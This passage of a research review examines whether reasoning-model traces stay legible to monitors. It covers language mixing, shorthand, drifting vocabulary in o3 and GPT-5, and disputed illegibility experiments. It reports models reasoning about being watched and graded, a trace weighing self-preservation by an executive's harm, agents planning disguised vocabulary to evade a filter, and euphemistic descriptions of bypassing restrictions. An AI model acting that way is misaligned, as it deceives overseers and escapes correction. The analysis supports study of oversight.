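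Most individual switches did not change the result. Li and colleagues compared results with and without a switch at particular points in the Gaokao traces, including some switches that they forced. In the larger part of this data, 77% of the switches left the result unchanged, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9% did the reverse. A small program trained to predict which switches would help raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. Helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by about three to two, but Li and colleagues' description of mixing as a deliberate strategy is a strong one for a behavior that usually has no effect.

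Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for the gains. They gave models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted each trace to particular scripts. On Hindi puzzles, reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to its original level. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, models did best in the usual script of the puzzle's language. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did not improve on the better of the two alone.

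A model therefore seems to benefit from using a language in which it reasons well, and to gain little from alternating between languages. This would explain both of Li and colleagues' results, since English was probably the stronger language for MATH500 and Chinese for the Gaokao. It also fits the finding in *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) that fine-tuning on 100 to 250 examples made models reason in the user's language but markedly reduced their accuracy.

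*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) looked for similar patterns in more than 80,000 traces. Correct answers were more common when English dominated the trace and when the words on either side of a switch had the right meaning. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and a model might switch more often because it is already struggling.

### Signs of the same preference inside the network

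Wang and colleagues also found that, across 15 languages, models mixed languages most often when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing increased with the difficulty of the puzzle and was more pronounced in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, as one would expect if training rewards depend only on the answer.

DeepSeek's fix did not carry over fully to languages other than English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of a trace is in the same language. R1 scored 0.02 on English puzzles and 0.08 on Chinese ones, but 0.22 on Hindi and 0.48 on French. A low score does not mean that the trace is in the same language as the question, because an all-English trace in reply to a Japanese question also scores zero.

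The researchers examined the models' layers with the logit lens, the same method that revealed intermediate results behind filler dots. When one R1-derived model worked on Hindi puzzles, the values in most layers corresponded to Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As puzzles got harder, the Latin share rose both in the layers and in the written trace. For Hindi and Arabic, the correlations between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 in three models.

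On this account, an English word in a Hindi trace is a sign that the model's processing was already closer to English. Such a trace may record the computation more directly than one shaped by a language reward. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty would correlate. Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero or identify which stage of training the preference came from.

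### Mixing in 2026

Language mixing persists in later models and has sometimes increased. DeepSeek's V3.2 still occasionally includes Chinese words in English traces, some of them mistyped, although DeepSeek trained it with a language-consistency reward. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured the use of non-Latin scripts in the traces of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from February 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, 0.55% of tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

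Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. They also appeared more often when the model's reasoning had degenerated into loops, so the average probably combines harmless substitutions with symptoms of breakdown. The average excludes any French or Spanish because it counts scripts, not languages.

### What a reader loses

Someone who reads both languages can follow most of the published examples. In one, QwQ-32B-Preview writes in Chinese that division fails when x = 0, and uses English only for the word "undefined". Li and colleagues point out that the English term is more precise, because one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest "not yet defined". The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it switched languages completely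 when it was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem, so such a switch is a useful sign of trouble for a monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) is much stricter, giving a legibility score of 0 to any trace that departs from the language of the prompt, even one entirely in clear English in reply to a Chinese question. Its rationale is that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly. This is sensible for detecting anomalies, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether anyone can understand the trace. The paper acknowledges that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models with a dominant reasoning language.

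Mixing languages could also, in principle, hide information. If 100 words in a trace could each appear equally well in English or Chinese, the choices could carry 100 bits, and translating the trace into one language would erase them. Blocking English also removes any such code, because it leaves the model no choice of language. QwQ-32B-Preview still solved about 85% of MATH500 under that restriction, and its preference for English in mathematics is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. A code in the choice of language therefore can't account for much of how these traces help the model, at least on maths problems.

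An AI monitor that reads English and Chinese well should understand traces that mix them almost as well as a bilingual person would. The risk of misreading is higher with less common languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, swapped traces between languages and found that how useful the traces were to reasoning models varied substantially with the language of the prompt. They didn't test monitors, but monitors are usually language models too and may have similar weaknesses.

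Readable text can also contain errors that are hard to notice. Lin and Jurgens had a language model rate traces written in response to Burmese prompts. The language switches scored well for fluency but less well for accuracy, because the words fitted the sentence but had the wrong meaning. A monitor could translate such a trace into good English and still misunderstand the reasoning step.

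## Shorthand and private vocabulary

A bilingual reader can follow a trace that mixes English and Chinese, but can't use a dictionary to work out what "perch" or "marrow" means in the illegible version of the shop sum. Real traces contain similar words, leave out verbs, and repeat phrases for no obvious reason. These features fall into three different kinds, though people often describe them all as a model drifting away from English.

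A model using clipped grammar leaves out small words and abbreviates names, as people do in rough notes. Semantic drift occurs when an ordinary word gradually takes on a new meaning during training, as when OpenAI's o3 came to write "Redwood" for almost any kind of safety test. Some passages also repeat words with no apparent meaning, such as o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One way to compare these patterns is by whether a reader could follow the trace with a glossary of the odd words.

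### Clipped grammar

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model whose full traces anyone can read, uses heavily clipped grammar on long logic puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the model must work out the order of several events, named after animals, from a list of constraints. A program can generate endless puzzles of this type, so the model has almost certainly never seen a particular one before.

V3.2 begins these puzzles in nearly complete sentences, although it already drops an occasional verb. Much later in the same trace, it writes in fragments and leaves out spaces as well as verbs. Two crude counts show the change. Forms of "to be" become a smaller share of the words, whatever the temperature setting (which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens). The model also omits the space after punctuation more often, writing "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4".

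DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty, which gives longer traces slightly less reward. It is easy to imagine how this could produce a private language. The model would shorten its words to avoid the penalty, further training would make the abbreviations denser, and eventually nobody would be able to read them. But the length and cost of a trace depend on its tokens, not its letters, so abbreviations that evolved this way should take fewer tokens than the words they replace. In one puzzle, V3.2 gave the animals these shorter names:

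| Full word | Tokens | V3.2's abbreviation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of the four abbreviations saves a token, and two use one more than the full word. Common words usually have their own token, while a rare string like "Dg" takes two. The abbreviations do not save tokens later in the trace either. One passage of V3.2's shorthand takes 92 tokens, but only 89 with the full words restored.

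"Dg" does save a letter, which matters to a person writing by hand or typing. People's rough notes are full of such abbreviations, and language models learn from a lot of human writing. V3.2 is therefore more likely to be imitating these notes, including habits that don't help a language model, than inventing an efficient code.

The mistyped Chinese words that sometimes appear in models' traces support the same conclusion. One trace contains 也不知到, which makes no sense, in place of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". People often type Chinese in pinyin, spelling out the sound in Latin letters and then choosing a character. The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced dào, so people can easily choose the wrong one. Models don't enter characters this way, so the model presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

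The token counts are good evidence against an invented code, but the length penalty may still have pushed V3.2 towards the tersest of the styles it had learned from people. Dropping "is" saves a token, and the 89-token version restored only the shortened words, not the missing grammar. The penalty would not fully explain the pattern, because the penalty per token is the same at the start of a trace as at the end, yet V3.2 starts in fuller sentences. A harsher penalty might eventually favour abbreviations that do save tokens, but so far traces from other open models such as Ling and GLM use much the same note-like shorthand.

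A reader hardly needs a glossary for text like this, because the missing verbs are easy to supply and V3.2 lists its abbreviations before using them. A monitor given only the end of the trace would miss that list, but a developer can avoid this by giving the monitor the whole trace.

A dangerous thought can also be clear in clipped grammar. In November 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the test scenario, the model has instructions to promote American interests, and an executive called Kyle is about to delete it and replace it with a model that has different goals. Kyle's life is then in danger, and the model can cancel the emergency services. Its trace includes the words "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". The model did not cancel the emergency services in any of ten runs, but a monitor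 could see that it had considered what it would gain from Kyle's death or injury.

The risk is that a trace gets so dense that readers can't reconstruct the steps between its words. OpenAI published an example from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose entire calculation for one physics problem was "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". The problem concerns unstable particles that decay on their way to a wall. At a Lorentz factor of about 20 (the factor rises as a particle's speed approaches that of light), one third of them arrive, and the question is what factor would let two thirds arrive. For particles this fast, the fraction that arrives is close to:

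fraction = e^(−k/γ)

Here γ is the Lorentz factor, and k depends on the distance and the particle's lifetime. The first case gives k = 20 × ln(3). Setting the fraction to two thirds then gives γ = k ÷ ln(3/2), which is about 54.2.

A physicist can fill in those steps, but a glossary would not help anyone else, because every symbol already has its usual meaning. The example is not typical of Sol's reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to alternate upper- and lower-case letters throughout its trace, and Sol seems to have switched to symbols to get around the rule.

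### Familiar words with new meanings

The best evidence of semantic drift comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They examined several checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training.

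In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, beyond anything in the scenario it has been given. Such reasoning became more common during training. For example, on alignment tests, the share of traces in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks.

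As o3 metagamed more, it began to use unexpected words for whatever might be watching or scoring it, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". To measure the change, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used five test scenarios, such as an impossible programming task and a repeated game in which players can cooperate or betray each other. At each checkpoint, they counted how often o3 used each word and how often the word referred to something outside the scenario's story. In the game, for instance, "scoreboard" might mean the players' running totals, which are part of the story, or whatever determines the model's reward in training.

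Early in training, o3 rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to oversight from outside the scenario. Longer traces alone don't explain the growth in metagaming, because in a scenario about falsifying a log, it rose steadily while the length of the traces stayed about the same.

The counts show that o3 began using the words to refer to different things, which is weaker evidence than a change in meaning would be. Someone who takes up fishing will use "bank" more often for the side of a river, but the word still means what it did. o3 was reasoning about oversight more, so its words for watching and scoring would have referred to oversight more often even if their meanings had not changed. "Watchers" is also close to its normal sense when it refers to people who monitor a model, and most readers could probably guess who was meant.

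"Redwood" is a clearer case, because o3 used the name of one organisation, Redwood Research, for a whole field. Across the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and its use of the word peaked at about once every 2,900 tokens. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed tests to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, since the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. The name even appeared alongside mentions of pharmaceutical quality control and mine safety, mostly when the model was reasoning about similar tasks that it may have made up.

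A monitor needs to know about this usage. If a model wrote "Redwood is probably checking this", a literal reader would conclude that it had a false belief about a company. A reader with a glossary would see that the model had correctly guessed it was in a safety test. Developers want to know when a model has guessed this, because it may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it.

### Why some words are harder to spot

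In an earlier study, Schoen and other researchers compared word frequencies in o3's traces and in ordinary web text from 2017 to find extreme outliers. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. At that ratio, a word that occurs once in every ten million words online would occur six times in every thousand words of a trace.

Words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" were much harder to find, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya identified them only after extensive manual review. A frequency count doesn't distinguish between a word's senses, so a familiar word with a new meaning stands out only if the model also uses it far more than people do. Even if "scoreboard" appeared ten times as often in traces as on the web, it would be hard to pick out, because many words used in their usual sense would show a similar increase just because traces are about different subjects. Human readers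 can also miss the new meaning, because the surrounding sentences are grammatical and the word's usual meaning nearly fits.

A glossary would help a great deal with this kind of vocabulary, but someone has to read many traces to compile it. It might also need updating during training, because o3's usage changed between checkpoints. A monitor with an old glossary could confidently misread the trace.

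Some of o3's reasoning is unclear even when the vocabulary is familiar. In one trace, it used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. In another, it called the same test both an evaluation and a training environment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. They also could not tell directly from the traces why o3 had misbehaved in some of the scenarios. o3 may not have had a settled view that clearer wording could have revealed.

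### Repeated words with no evident sense

In the traces from before safety training, odd words mostly appear in sentences that otherwise make sense. When told not to write code, o3 reasoned that using code was "parted of conversation" and that someone could "inspect vantage of conversation", then decided it had better obey. The wording is strange, but the worry about getting caught is clear enough. The released model's extreme repetition seems to have come mainly from later safety training.

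Some of that repetition consists of fixed phrases. The word "marinade" occurs 114 times in one collection of o3's traces, and 100 of these are in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", in a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose. A glossary entry for "marinade" is hard to write because people work out what an unknown word means by comparing the different contexts in which it appears, and this one nearly always appears in the same phrase.

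Other words appear in more varied sentences, some of them readable. For example, o3 wrote that one instruction "overshadows" another, where most people would say "overrides". But it also wrote "They may test overshadow", where the word is used as a noun and its meaning is unclear. The two forms may be less closely related for the model than they look. "Overshadow" is a single token, while "overshadows" is three tokens, none of them the token for "overshadow". The model could therefore have learned to use one form strangely without changing how it uses the other.

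In 2025, METR published similar passages from GPT-5, the successor to o3. In one, which METR chose as an extreme case, the model plans code for training and saving another model. Its remarks about the code alternate with phrases such as "Now overshadow", "Now sedation" and "Now Balanced". In several places, stray quotation marks appear where a word should be.

Another excerpt comes from a task in which GPT-5 had to get a weaker model to solve programming problems. GPT-5 wrote that it "must ensure marinade", then referred to calling the weaker model. METR saw the word "marinade" many times in GPT-5's traces but could not establish what it meant.

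Users then asked GPT-5 what "marinade" meant. In one reply, it confidently defined the word as a requirement that the solution must include. Other replies gave "let this soak in" and unrelated suggestions. In a new conversation, GPT-5 has no record of the computation behind the earlier trace, so it is guessing from the excerpt much as a human reader would.

The same word can be understandable in one trace and baffling in another. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was deciding whether to reuse existing solutions to a set of programming problems, 76 of 117 of which already had one in the language it needed. It considered skipping a check to save time, but added that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions". The phrase probably means code that looks valid but isn't, and METR links it to the model's doubts about whether a solution is valid. "Illusions" seems to have a usable meaning here,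 unlike in o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Nobody has produced a working glossary for the least legible passages. The words may have no meaning, or their meaning may depend so much on context that a single definition would mislead. A monitor can still learn something from the surrounding text, because o3 sometimes repeats a phrase many times and then resumes its reasoning in more ordinary language. But reading the trace cannot show whether the repeated words helped o3 reach the answer.

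### What outsiders have seen

Researchers often publish excerpts because they are strange, so these excerpts are a poor guide to how often strange language occurs. The comparison with web text is better evidence, and shows that the odd words were common in o3. The words were also more common in its answers to difficult science questions than in tests for scheming, so artificial test scenarios can't be the whole explanation. However, a high count of "overshadow" does not show how many passages a reader would fail to understand.

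Better estimates would require more access than outsiders usually have. OpenAI gives users summaries of its models' traces, which can leave out odd wording or tidy it up. METR could read some of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's original traces, but under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato has said that redactions to the earlier GPT-5 report included some of the longer trace extracts but did not affect the conclusions.

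The samples are also small. METR examined 81 transcripts from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 31 from AI research tasks and 50 from scenarios that tested for misbehaviour or strategic deception. It found several instances of non-standard language like GPT-5's. There was limited evidence that such language appeared less often than in GPT-5, but METR considered the sample too small for confident conclusions. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had two days of access to GPT-6 Astra's visible traces. Apollo had no access to the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

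Other developers have at times shown more of their models' reasoning. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic said it shared the full traces of its Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but a small fraction of cases. The contributor also recalls that Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces looked particularly well structured before Google stopped making them public, but never measured them systematically.

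### Models released in 2026

Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from their developers' own descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This jargon could be established technical terms, which a specialist can look up, or words that the model uses in its own way, so it is unclear how much a glossary would help.

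Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Sonnet 5, in a passage that appears in *claude sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*. The model showed somewhat more illegible reasoning than other recent models, though this reasoning was generally not completely inscrutable. The company describes occasional stretches of highly compressed reasoning, including strangely structured passages on a maths problem. These stretches sound more like clipped notes than like o3's repetition.

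OpenAI found a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, on programming tasks that the model could complete only by getting around a restriction. Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation, which means dividing a program into separate parts, while GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write more openly that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI considers Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and somewhat less legible, but not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything. A glossary of odd words would not help readers detect this problem, because "modularisation" has its normal meaning here but misdescribes what the model did.

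In one incident, models did decide to change their vocabulary to avoid detection. A Hacker News commenter quotes a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* about several Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems and had accidentally been given the same working directory and shared resources. The agents began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping them, so they decided to use a "disguised vocabulary". They used that plain English name for the plan, which made it easy to spot. Deciding to disguise words is also much easier than disguising a long calculation, which models have found very hard in experiments. These agents had a reason to conceal their meaning, and there is no sign that V3.2 had one for writing "Dg" or o3 for writing "Redwood".

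## Whether illegible passages contribute to the answer

Outsiders cannot test whether o3's repeated words help, because they cannot make it continue from an edited trace. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) therefore studied models whose traces anyone can read and edit. He reported that several wrote text that was very hard to follow, and that one did worse without that text. A badly configured copy of R1 probably produced some of the strangest text, as Jose has since accepted. His other results have more than one explanation.

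### Fourteen models on hard science questions

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

He split the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility, with low scores for clear text. In one of R1's traces on a chemistry question, the opening scored 1. A later chunk scored 5 because of phrases like "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D", where "benz Sibelius" stands in for benzyne. By the end, the trace was mostly unrelated words and scored 8, although it still gave an answer.

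R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. The Claude models stayed readable, possibly because of how Anthropic trained them, but every other reasoning model sometimes wrote illegible text. Traces usually began clearly and became less legible as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for their length. The final answers were always readable, so he doubted that the models had lost the ability to write coherently.

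Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause of the illegible text, because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced any. In his post, he found little connection between a model's size and its legibility. According to the abstract on the NeurIPS website, larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way. Both can be true if differences in training hide the effect of size when all the models are compared together.

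### A fault in the hosting

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had often used R1 through the same service and found its traces long but fluent, even on hard questions. But badly configured copies of R1 sometimes produced what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", words that look almost randomly chosen. Jose's examples looked like token soup and unlike the set of odd words that o3 reuses.

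Jose first replied that, as he remembered it, the hosts that returned readable traces advertised a compressed R1, with weights stored at lower precision, while hosts without that label fairly consistently returned illegible traces. If so, the illegible text came from the more faithful copies of the model.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code on a different host:

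| R1's results | Jose's host | New host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new traces scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, with average scores of 7 or more, 78% of answers were wrong on his host and 48% on the new one. Both hosts appear to have used the same reduced precision, so compression does not explain the difference. The gain in accuracy is the most informative result, because a damaged copy of R1 on the new host should have done worse.

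Jose found this convincing. He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results, that the paper did not support some of its claims, and that he should have compared R1's performance on different hosts. He had also heard that the grader gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

Others had trouble reproducing the results too. The pseudonymous author 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from models such as Ling, MiniMax and DeepSeek, partly to check Jose's findings, and could not get similarly unintelligible text without contriving it, but acknowledged that the attempt might have been at fault. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar difficulties with open models and warns about relying on AI graders. A comment under Jose's post adds that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that some might have been penalising Chinese words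 that made sense in context.

Jose's figures for R1 are therefore unreliable. His figure for R1-Zero is also doubtful, although DeepSeek's report of language mixing in that model does not depend on outside hosts. Nobody in this exchange reran QwQ, the model Jose used to test whether illegible text matters. He thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but he is not confident. The dispute does not affect the evidence on o3, which came from OpenAI and its research partners.

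### Cutting QwQ's traces short

Jose reasoned that if only the readable text helped QwQ reach its answers, the model should answer nearly as well from that text alone. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more for illegibility, gave QwQ the text before it, and made it answer immediately. When he let QwQ continue reasoning instead, it often wrote at least as much text as it had been given. Repeating the experiment with 500-character chunks gave similar results.

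The post reports 36% more wrong answers after this cut, while the conference abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. Both figures could describe the same results. For example, if QwQ answered 81 of 200 questions correctly with its full traces and 38 with the shortened ones, correct answers would fall by 53% and wrong answers would rise from 119 to 162, or 36%. A drop from 68% correct to 32% would also fit if the 36% means percentage points. But Jose's grading included partly correct answers and he ran the test more than once, so the two figures may come from different counts or different runs.

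Either way, the drop is large, but it doesn't show that the illegible words helped. In the illegible version of the shop sum, cutting the trace just before the first "perch" leaves only "seventeen 24s" and removes the readable numbers 408, 403 and 811. Jose's cut likewise removed everything from the start of the illegible chunk onward, including any readable steps.

Cutting a perfectly ordinary trace also does great damage. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, made the open model Qwen3-32B answer AIME problems from part of its trace:

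| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers | Kept part already contains the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

Accuracy rose and fell with how often the model had already written down the answer. Putting the sentences of a full trace in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points across the models and benchmarks. This suggests that a model with a finished trace mostly takes its answer from the sentence that states the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that explicit answer text in a trace influences the final answer more than the steps leading up to it. Since QwQ's traces became illegible towards the end, Jose's cut would often have removed the sentence that stated the result.

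Truncation also leaves the model fewer positions at which to compute, and it may cut the trace off mid-thought, which rarely happens in training. Cutting readable traces of similar length at the same point would show how much of the drop comes from these effects.

### Illegible traces are right about as often

Jose also took 100 samples from QwQ on each question and compared the legibility of each trace with whether its answer was correct. More legible traces were more likely to reach the correct answer on some questions and less likely on others. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of this size accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in correctness.

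This is compatible with the truncation result because the two tests make different comparisons. Truncation compares having an illegible passage with having no passage there, while the correlation compares a trace containing illegible passages with another complete trace on the same question. Suppose QwQ writes 50 messy traces and 50 clear ones, and 30 of each lead to the right answer, so legibility has no correlation with correctness. If cutting the messy traces short leaves only 14 of them right, the missing text contained something useful, but the model could have written it just as well in plain English.

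Illegible text could also be helping even if its correlation with correctness is near zero. If QwQ tends to become illegible when it is struggling, the illegible text might make some attempts succeed and still appear no more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. The commenter who discussed inconsistent graders tested this more directly by giving QwQ complete traces and measuring how much each one raised its accuracy. The less legible traces helped more, but the difference disappeared after accounting for length. Longer traces are often less legible and may help because they contain more reasoning.

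### Three explanations

Jose considered three explanations for illegible text. It could be an artefact of unstable training that is of no use to the model. It could be an efficient private code that lets the model fit more reasoning into fewer words or use concepts that English expresses poorly. Or it could be vestigial text that training has reinforced even though it carries no reasoning.

He considers a private code unlikely because, if the code worked better than English, illegible traces should lead to correct answers more often. This is a reasonable argument against QwQ having a code better than English, but it does not rule out a code or private vocabulary that works about as well, which would be enough to prevent a monitor from following the reasoning.

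Jose rejected the strongest version of the artefact explanation because accuracy fell after truncation. But truncation also removed readable reasoning, so the illegible words could still have been useless. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) reports nonsense tokens that appeared to have no function, but notes that a model might learn to use them in longer training. This could happen even if the tokens first appeared by accident, because they would already be in the model's reasoning.

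The term "vestigial" comes from Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), which compares such text to organs that remain from earlier stages of evolution. Because reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts, it can leave useless words in place if they don't lower the reward. The words may have been useful before the model learned to do the same work internally, or they may never have been useful.

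Biddulph's evidence comes from a version of the loan-application task in which training rewarded a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote a trace. At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi forced the model to answer without writing a trace. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with instructions to reason, and 81.3% with instructions only to give a recommendation.

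So the model could do most of the task without its trace. Biddulph attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar situation. Accuracy differed by nearly 8 points between the two sets of instructions, which supports this explanation, since only the prompt had changed. But the better of these results was still 18 points below the original accuracy, and the experiment does not establish that unfamiliarity explains that gap too.

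The loan experiments also show that rewards can shape a trace without making it more useful. Training usually made the model mention an attribute, such as an applicant's income, more often if considering it initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if it correlated with wrong ones. A rule that favoured people with negative incomes could therefore teach the model to avoid discussing income, because it would initially treat a high income as a good sign and answer wrongly. The irrelevant remarks it made instead did not have to contain encoded reasoning.

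A commenter objected that a length penalty should remove most vestigial text, because useless words would then reduce the reward. Biddulph agreed that it probably would. Developers could therefore test the explanation by penalising length and checking whether vestigial text becomes rarer. Biddulph also warned that such a penalty might encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

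Jose uses "vestigial" more loosely, to include words that are useful because they trigger forward passes in which the model reasons. Biddulph objected that a useful word is not vestigial. Removing a meaningless word might still disrupt a model that has learned to produce it, even if the word neither supplies information nor allows extra computation.

Different words in the same trace may also have different explanations. Bronson Schoen is almost certain that o3's identical repeated phrases do nothing, but thinks it would be a mistake to remove "Redwood", which o3 sometimes uses meaningfully. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to explain a string of its own odd words, it tried ciphers and synonyms, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. If a loop like that does any computation, it does so very inefficiently. o3's failure to explain the words is weaker evidence that they do nothing, because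 a model might be able to use a word without being able to describe its function.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

A model can benefit from a trace even if nothing in it is relevant to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Stechly, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Because each step has an exact meaning, a program could check whether a trace was valid.

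The researchers then trained another model on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. They trained a third model on the paths without any traces. The table shows how often each model found a valid path, for two sets of training and test mazes.

| Training traces | Trained and tested on ordinary mazes | Trained on randomly placed walls, tested on cave-like mazes |
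| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 62.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 95.4% |

The model trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze it was given. Its traces remained invalid after reinforcement learning for correct paths, which raised its accuracy on ordinary mazes to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces. When a model trained on correct traces for mazes with randomly placed walls received the same kind of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

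The swapped traces had no connection to the mazes, so the model could not have learned from them to write down useful steps. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps extra positions for computation or an effect on how the network learned. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that the benefit depends on a consistent pattern in the training data. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping most of them brought it back up. This result fits, because a model trained on a mixture has no consistent pattern to learn.

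These results make the vestigial explanation more plausible, but they provide little evidence of how often it is true. The researchers supplied the irrelevant traces, whereas o3's words emerged in training. The swapped traces were also orderly records of the wrong search, not gibberish.

The content of a trace also matters much more on some tasks. He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine up to 128 rotations in order, with 60 possible results. The models were always right with their traces, but when filler or random tokens replaced the traces, they were right less than 2% of the time, about as often as guessing. On a task like this, the part of the trace that carries the running result cannot be vestigial, even if it looks strange.

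### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Biddulph proposed a test that avoids the main problems with truncation. A researcher would collect a model's traces and answers, then fine-tune one copy of the model on traces with only the illegible words deleted and another on traces with only those words replaced by dots. The fine-tuning would let each copy get used to the change. A third copy, fine-tuned on the original traces, would show whether the extra training itself had affected accuracy.

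| What the odd words do | Accuracy after deleting them | Accuracy after replacing them with dots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (an artefact or vestigial) | Same as the third copy | Same as the third copy |
| Provide extra positions | Lower | Same as the third copy |
| Carry information | Lower | Lower |

If accuracy fell in both cases, researchers could train another copy on traces with the odd words translated into plain English. If accuracy then recovered fully, that would mean the words were a private vocabulary that English could replace. If the dots restored accuracy, extra computation would be only one possible reason, as Baherwani and colleagues found with filler.

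The table cannot show whether the illegible text is vestigial or an artefact of instability, because neither has a function in the finished model. A researcher would need copies of the model saved during training to tell them apart. If the text is vestigial, the odd words should have been more common in rewarded attempts than in unrewarded ones when they began to spread. An artefact need not show that pattern.

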